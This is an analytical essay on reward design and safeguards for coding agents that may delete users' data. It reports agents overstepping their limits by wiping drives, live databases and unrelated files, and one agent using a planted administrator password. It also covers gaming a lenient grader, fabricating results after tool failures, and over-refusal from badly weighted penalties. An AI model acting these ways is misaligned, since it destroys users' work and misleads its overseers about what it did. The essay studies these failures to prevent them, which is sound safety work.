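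A reasonable reward is *T* − 3*L* − 0.01*C*. *T* is 1 if all 12 recordings end up in the folder and 0 otherwise. *L* is the share of recordings whose contents no longer exist anywhere in the container, and *C* is the number of commands spent on looking. The averages are:

| What the model does | Task score alone | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the files without looking | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| Looks, creates the folder again if necessary, then moves | 1.00 | 0.99 |
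| Leaves the files alone | 0 | 0 |

Here the task score alone favours looking, because the lost files are the ones the task is about. The comparison of files matters more when faults are rare. If the folder were missing in only one rollout in 200, a reward of *T* − 0.01*C* would give 0.995 for moving files without looking and 0.990 for looking, so the model would learn not to look. The penalty for lost files lowers the first figure to about 0.981, so looking scores higher again. The comparison also catches losses the task score doesn't measure, such as when an agent clears a cache but wipes the rest of the drive too.

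Loss has to be defined carefully. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) marks a run if any file from the original project is missing at the end and nobody asked for its removal. Comparing file names would count every moved recording as missing, so the comparison uses fingerprints. Partnership on AI describes a simpler penalty from earlier reinforcement-learning work, which punished an agent for every change from the starting state, and warns that this is easy to measure but a bad measure of side effects. In this task, it would punish the agent for moving the recordings at all.

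*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) offers a usable test for files that the request doesn't mention. Their loss is unintended if the user didn't ask for it and a careful agent could have finished the task without it. Deleting temporary files that the task generated can be part of the job, but deleting other people's files from the same temporary folder is not.

The comparison should also cover files outside the project folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the computer. A deletion inside a project could therefore destroy files outside it.

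The model might learn to check anything it has just created before later steps depend on it, or it might learn only to run `ls` after `mkdir`. To make the broader lesson more likely, the developer would vary the fault, using an unset variable in one rollout and a query with the wrong filter in another. *SENTINEL* (2026) argues for choosing tasks according to the model's current failures, because a fixed set can become too easy and waste rollouts, as this task would once the model always checks for the folder.

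### How a careless reward goes wrong

In the table, a model that hasn't yet learned to check before moving files earns −0.13 for attempting the task and 0 for refusing, so it may learn to refuse. With faults in 30% of rollouts, attempting earns less than refusing whenever the weight on lost files is above about 2.5. One way to avoid this is to start training with fewer faults. At 10%, moving files without checking earns about 0.63, which gives the model a reason to keep attempting the task until it finds a better strategy.

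Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, saw something similar in practice. They trained small models partly on tasks that the models should decline because the necessary tool was missing. When they tested one of these models, Falcon3-3B, in an unfamiliar online shop, it had become harmless because it did almost nothing. It made 0.01 tool calls per task, compared with 6.2 after the same training without the tasks it should decline.

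A model can also learn to ask about everything. Suppose questions carry no penalty and a simulated user truthfully answers "Does the folder exist?" Asking then earns a reward of 1.00, while looking earns 0.99. But a real user may be a beginner like Gupta, who would be a poor person to ask. If the simulated user instead approves every proposal, the answers contain no information about the folder, and the model still loses the files after getting approval. A small penalty for each question helps, as long as it is larger than the penalty for looking.

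Rewarding checks directly is worse, because a model that earns a bonus for every `ls` will run it where nothing depends on the result, or after it has moved the files, when it is too late. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), agents write down what they believe at each turn and are rewarded for acting accordingly. This improved accuracy, but adding a reward for the written belief itself did not. One variant of the training produced agents that doubted their beliefs more and kept exploring. In one set of games, they ended half of their episodes without giving an answer, compared with 18% for the main version.

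The opposite correction, penalizing needless checks, could reward agents more for acting blindly. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary and penalizes unnecessary calls with a weight of 0.5. The judge sees the question and the call but not the state of the environment. If such a judge classified looking for a folder after creating it as unnecessary, and each look reduced the reward by 0.5, looking would earn 0.50 on the recordings task, compared with 0.70 for moving blindly. The method was meant for answering questions, where a wasted search does no harm. A check before a deletion is usually unnecessary too, in the sense that it finds nothing wrong.

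Graders that read text are easier to fool than fingerprint checks. *SWE-World* (2026) reports a training run in which the grader gave its verdicts without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the model began submitting short, invalid solutions that the grader accepted. Similarly, a grader that rewards the statement "I have verified that the folder exists" could reward a model that never checked.

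### Does practice in disposable containers make deletion free?

One explanation for careless deletions is the way developers train coding agents. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), every trial runs in a fresh, isolated sandbox, and a program then verifies the result. The argument is that if a model's reward depends only on finishing the task, deleting anything else never lowers its reward, so the model learns that deletion has no consequences.

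Developers can't sensibly stop training agents in containers, so the hypothesis is really a criticism of the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls containers non-negotiable for agents that can take real actions, because a model in reinforcement learning tries things nobody anticipated and could repeat an irreversible action thousands of times overnight.

At least one published reward fits the description. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) gives a model the score of the patch (a set of code changes) it submits, or zero if it submits none. Deleting a test database on the way to a good patch would not lower the reward, but deleting a source file that the program needs would appear in the patch and probably lower its score. So only deletions outside the patch go unpenalized, and these would include deletions of home folders, photo collections and live records.

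There is less evidence that such training makes models destructive. OpenAI's Codex models had trouble with users' edits, which fits the hypothesis. eWeek reports that OpenAI warned GPT-5.6 could assume an action was permitted unless explicitly prohibited, which is a safe assumption in a container. Both observations have other possible explanations.

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) comes closer to an experiment. After training on harmless coding tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 33% more often on one benchmark. On another, which tests dangerous code, its rate of carrying out harmful requests rose by 28% and its refusals fell by 17%. Training for performance alone can evidently make a model less cautious. But those requests were deliberately harmful, whereas an agent asked to clear a cache has no reason to refuse.

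*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) provides the best evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers trained agents first to be safe and then to be helpful, and the agents kept 84% of their improvement in safety. Later training on tasks therefore doesn't have to erase a model's caution, provided the model learned caution in the first place.

A more mundane explanation is that models learned to clear folders with `rm -rf` and `rmdir /s /q` from text written by programmers, who use the same commands. To distinguish this from the effect of training without a penalty for lost files, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalise only one for losing files, and count each copy's unrequested deletions in new environments. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, so the missing-penalty hypothesis remains plausible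 but largely untested. It also explains only part of what happened in 2025, because a model trained without the penalty may be less likely to check before deleting, but that doesn't account for it targeting a whole drive when the task was to clear the cache.

### Training and testing agents on tools that fail

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how four agents working with real files and small databases responded when a tool was made to malfunction. Across 2,100 runs, the agents found the correct answer in 19% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%.

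How often the agents made up an answer depended more on the type of fault than on the model. When the system denied access to a file, they made up an answer in 15.3% of runs and honestly reported failure in 78.1%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they made up an answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent added up half the rows of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Replit's empty query result and a `mkdir` that silently does nothing are more like partial data than denied access, because neither looks like an error.

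Most training on tool failure uses errors the model can see. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 50,000 examples in which a tool fails and the agent recovers. Google's Gemma 3 12B recovered from 23.75% of failures before the training and 89.68% afterwards. The share of failures in which it falsely reported success fell from 71% to about 17%.

Those numbers somewhat overstate the effect of the training, because the finished system also looked up similar failures in a catalogue while it worked. Without the catalogue, Gemma's recovery rate was 61.4%, so training accounts for a little over half of the improvement. GPT-5 also wrote the example recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so a model could have gained points just by recovering the way GPT-5 would.

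Recovery training may also put data at risk. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) warns that an agent which keeps trying new commands after several failures may do more damage than one that gets stuck.

Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether a trained habit of asking for confirmation carries over to new tools. They labelled 18 office tools by their effects and trained small models to ask the user before any irreversible action, such as deleting an event or sending an email. In 498 tasks, the number of such actions Qwen3-4B took without asking fell from 94 before training to zero after.

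In the online shop, where all the tools were new to the model, the same training made it pay, cancel or refund without asking more often. It did so 7 times in 547 tasks before the training, and 24 and 37 times after two versions of it. Adding the effects to the tools' descriptions, and renaming some of the tools during training, brought the number to 19. Training the model to decline when the available tools didn't fit the request raised it to 64. Another method reduced it to 5, but the success rate on the shop tasks was 16.6 percentage points lower than in the comparison group.

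Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had tied the habit to the names of the tools. By the same logic, a model that learned to check the result after running `mkdir` might not do so after creating a database table. These were small models that learned by imitating examples, so larger ones trained by reinforcement learning may generalise better. But I see no reason in these results to assume they will, and developers should test the habit on commands that were left out of training.

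Harnesses can also enforce checking. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) compared two harnesses for agents producing computer-aided designs, one of which required verification before the agent could declare the work finished. With that requirement, the number of faulty designs that agents declared finished fell from 14 in 156 to 5. By Gupta's account, a check at that stage would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

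*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) puts the check earlier. When a tool returns an error or times out, the harness checks whether the intended change took place before the agent tries again. But a `mkdir` that returns zero, the exit code for success, wouldn't trigger that check.

### The case for permissions

Many programmers would say that all this training is irrelevant, because no model should be able to delete live data. In Frontpage's copy of the Hacker News thread about Gupta's loss, a commenter called michaelt compares coding agents to a rocket company that keeps launching rockets until they stop exploding, and is bewildered that people connect such agents to a production database.

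If training made a model check properly in 99.9% of dangerous moments, and a million sessions a month included one such moment, the model would still go ahead unchecked in a thousand of them. A read-only login would block the command in all million. A company can also test a permission in a minute by trying a forbidden command, but it can't test a model's habit of checking that way, and the next model may not have the habit.

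*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reviews the Replit deletion, Grigorev's loss, and an April 2026 case at a company called PocketOS. The PocketOS agent was working on a test system when it found an overly powerful access token in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. In all three cases, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data was restored from copies it couldn't reach. PocketOS's hosting provider has since introduced a delay before deletions take effect.

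Kaya and colleagues then scripted 22 typical mistakes and ran them against four database systems, with no model involved. The minimum backup that each vendor recommends restored every tracked record that was lost, and no published training result comes close to that.

### Work that needs the permission

Permissions did less well when the same researchers put agents in charge. They gave six small open-weight models ordinary database jobs with hidden hazards, and limited them to the access that vendors recommend for applications. This reduced losses on six of the eight systems they could compare. But on four, including the widely used PostgreSQL and MySQL, the loss of original records hardly changed. The limits stopped agents from dropping whole tables and still let them delete rows, as most applications must. (Part of the remaining loss came from malicious instructions planted in the data.)

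In 24 of 4,032 trials with limited access, an agent used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in a table. Among trials with full access, the share with losses ranged from 3.0% for one model to 16.8% for another, about as wide as the range between database systems.

A sandbox would probably not have saved Gupta's files. They were inside the folder that the agent was allowed to change, and he had asked the agent to move them. An agent allowed to move files can also overwrite them. A strict sandbox would have blocked the command to create the new folder one level up, but Gupta wanted the files moved, so he would presumably have approved an exception, and the same commands would then have run.

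A sandbox would have helped Tassos more, since the rest of his drive had nothing to do with the project. But both losses happened on Windows, where protection was less mature. In November 2025, OpenAI still described Codex's Windows sandbox as experimental and offered Linux sandboxing inside Windows as the alternative.

Other evidence suggests that permitted actions are a large part of the problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agent did something the user hadn't authorised, such as changing the wrong item, in 15.2% of all runs and 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. The rates differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that finished similar shares of their tasks.

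In the 11 tests by Zhong and colleagues, the dangerous commands were routine, and few permission lists would block them. One command ran a formatter (a program that tidies source code) that also deleted two documentation files. Without YoloFS, none of the agents reliably prevented the damage.

Backups help in more of these cases than any other remedy, but only if someone has already made them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of work.

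| Remedy | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|
| Training the model to check | Commands that the harness garbles; tools unlike those in training; the occasional session in which the model doesn't check |
| Read-only logins and separate databases | Jobs that have to change live data; passwords left where the agent can read them |
| A sandbox around the project | The project's own files; requests that reach outside it |
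| A harness that checks each target | A wrong folder that looks like a reasonable target; programs that delete files as a side effect |
| Snapshots and backups | Work done since the last copy; copies that the agent can delete |

An exchange in the Hacker News thread shows how two of these can work together. The commenter gpm posted part of a session in which Claude meant to remove an unused function but deleted the entire source file. Claude noticed, wrote "Oops! I made a mistake", and ran an undo command. In gpm's view it was the wrong command, but it restored the file because gpm had told Claude to save a version after every terminal command.
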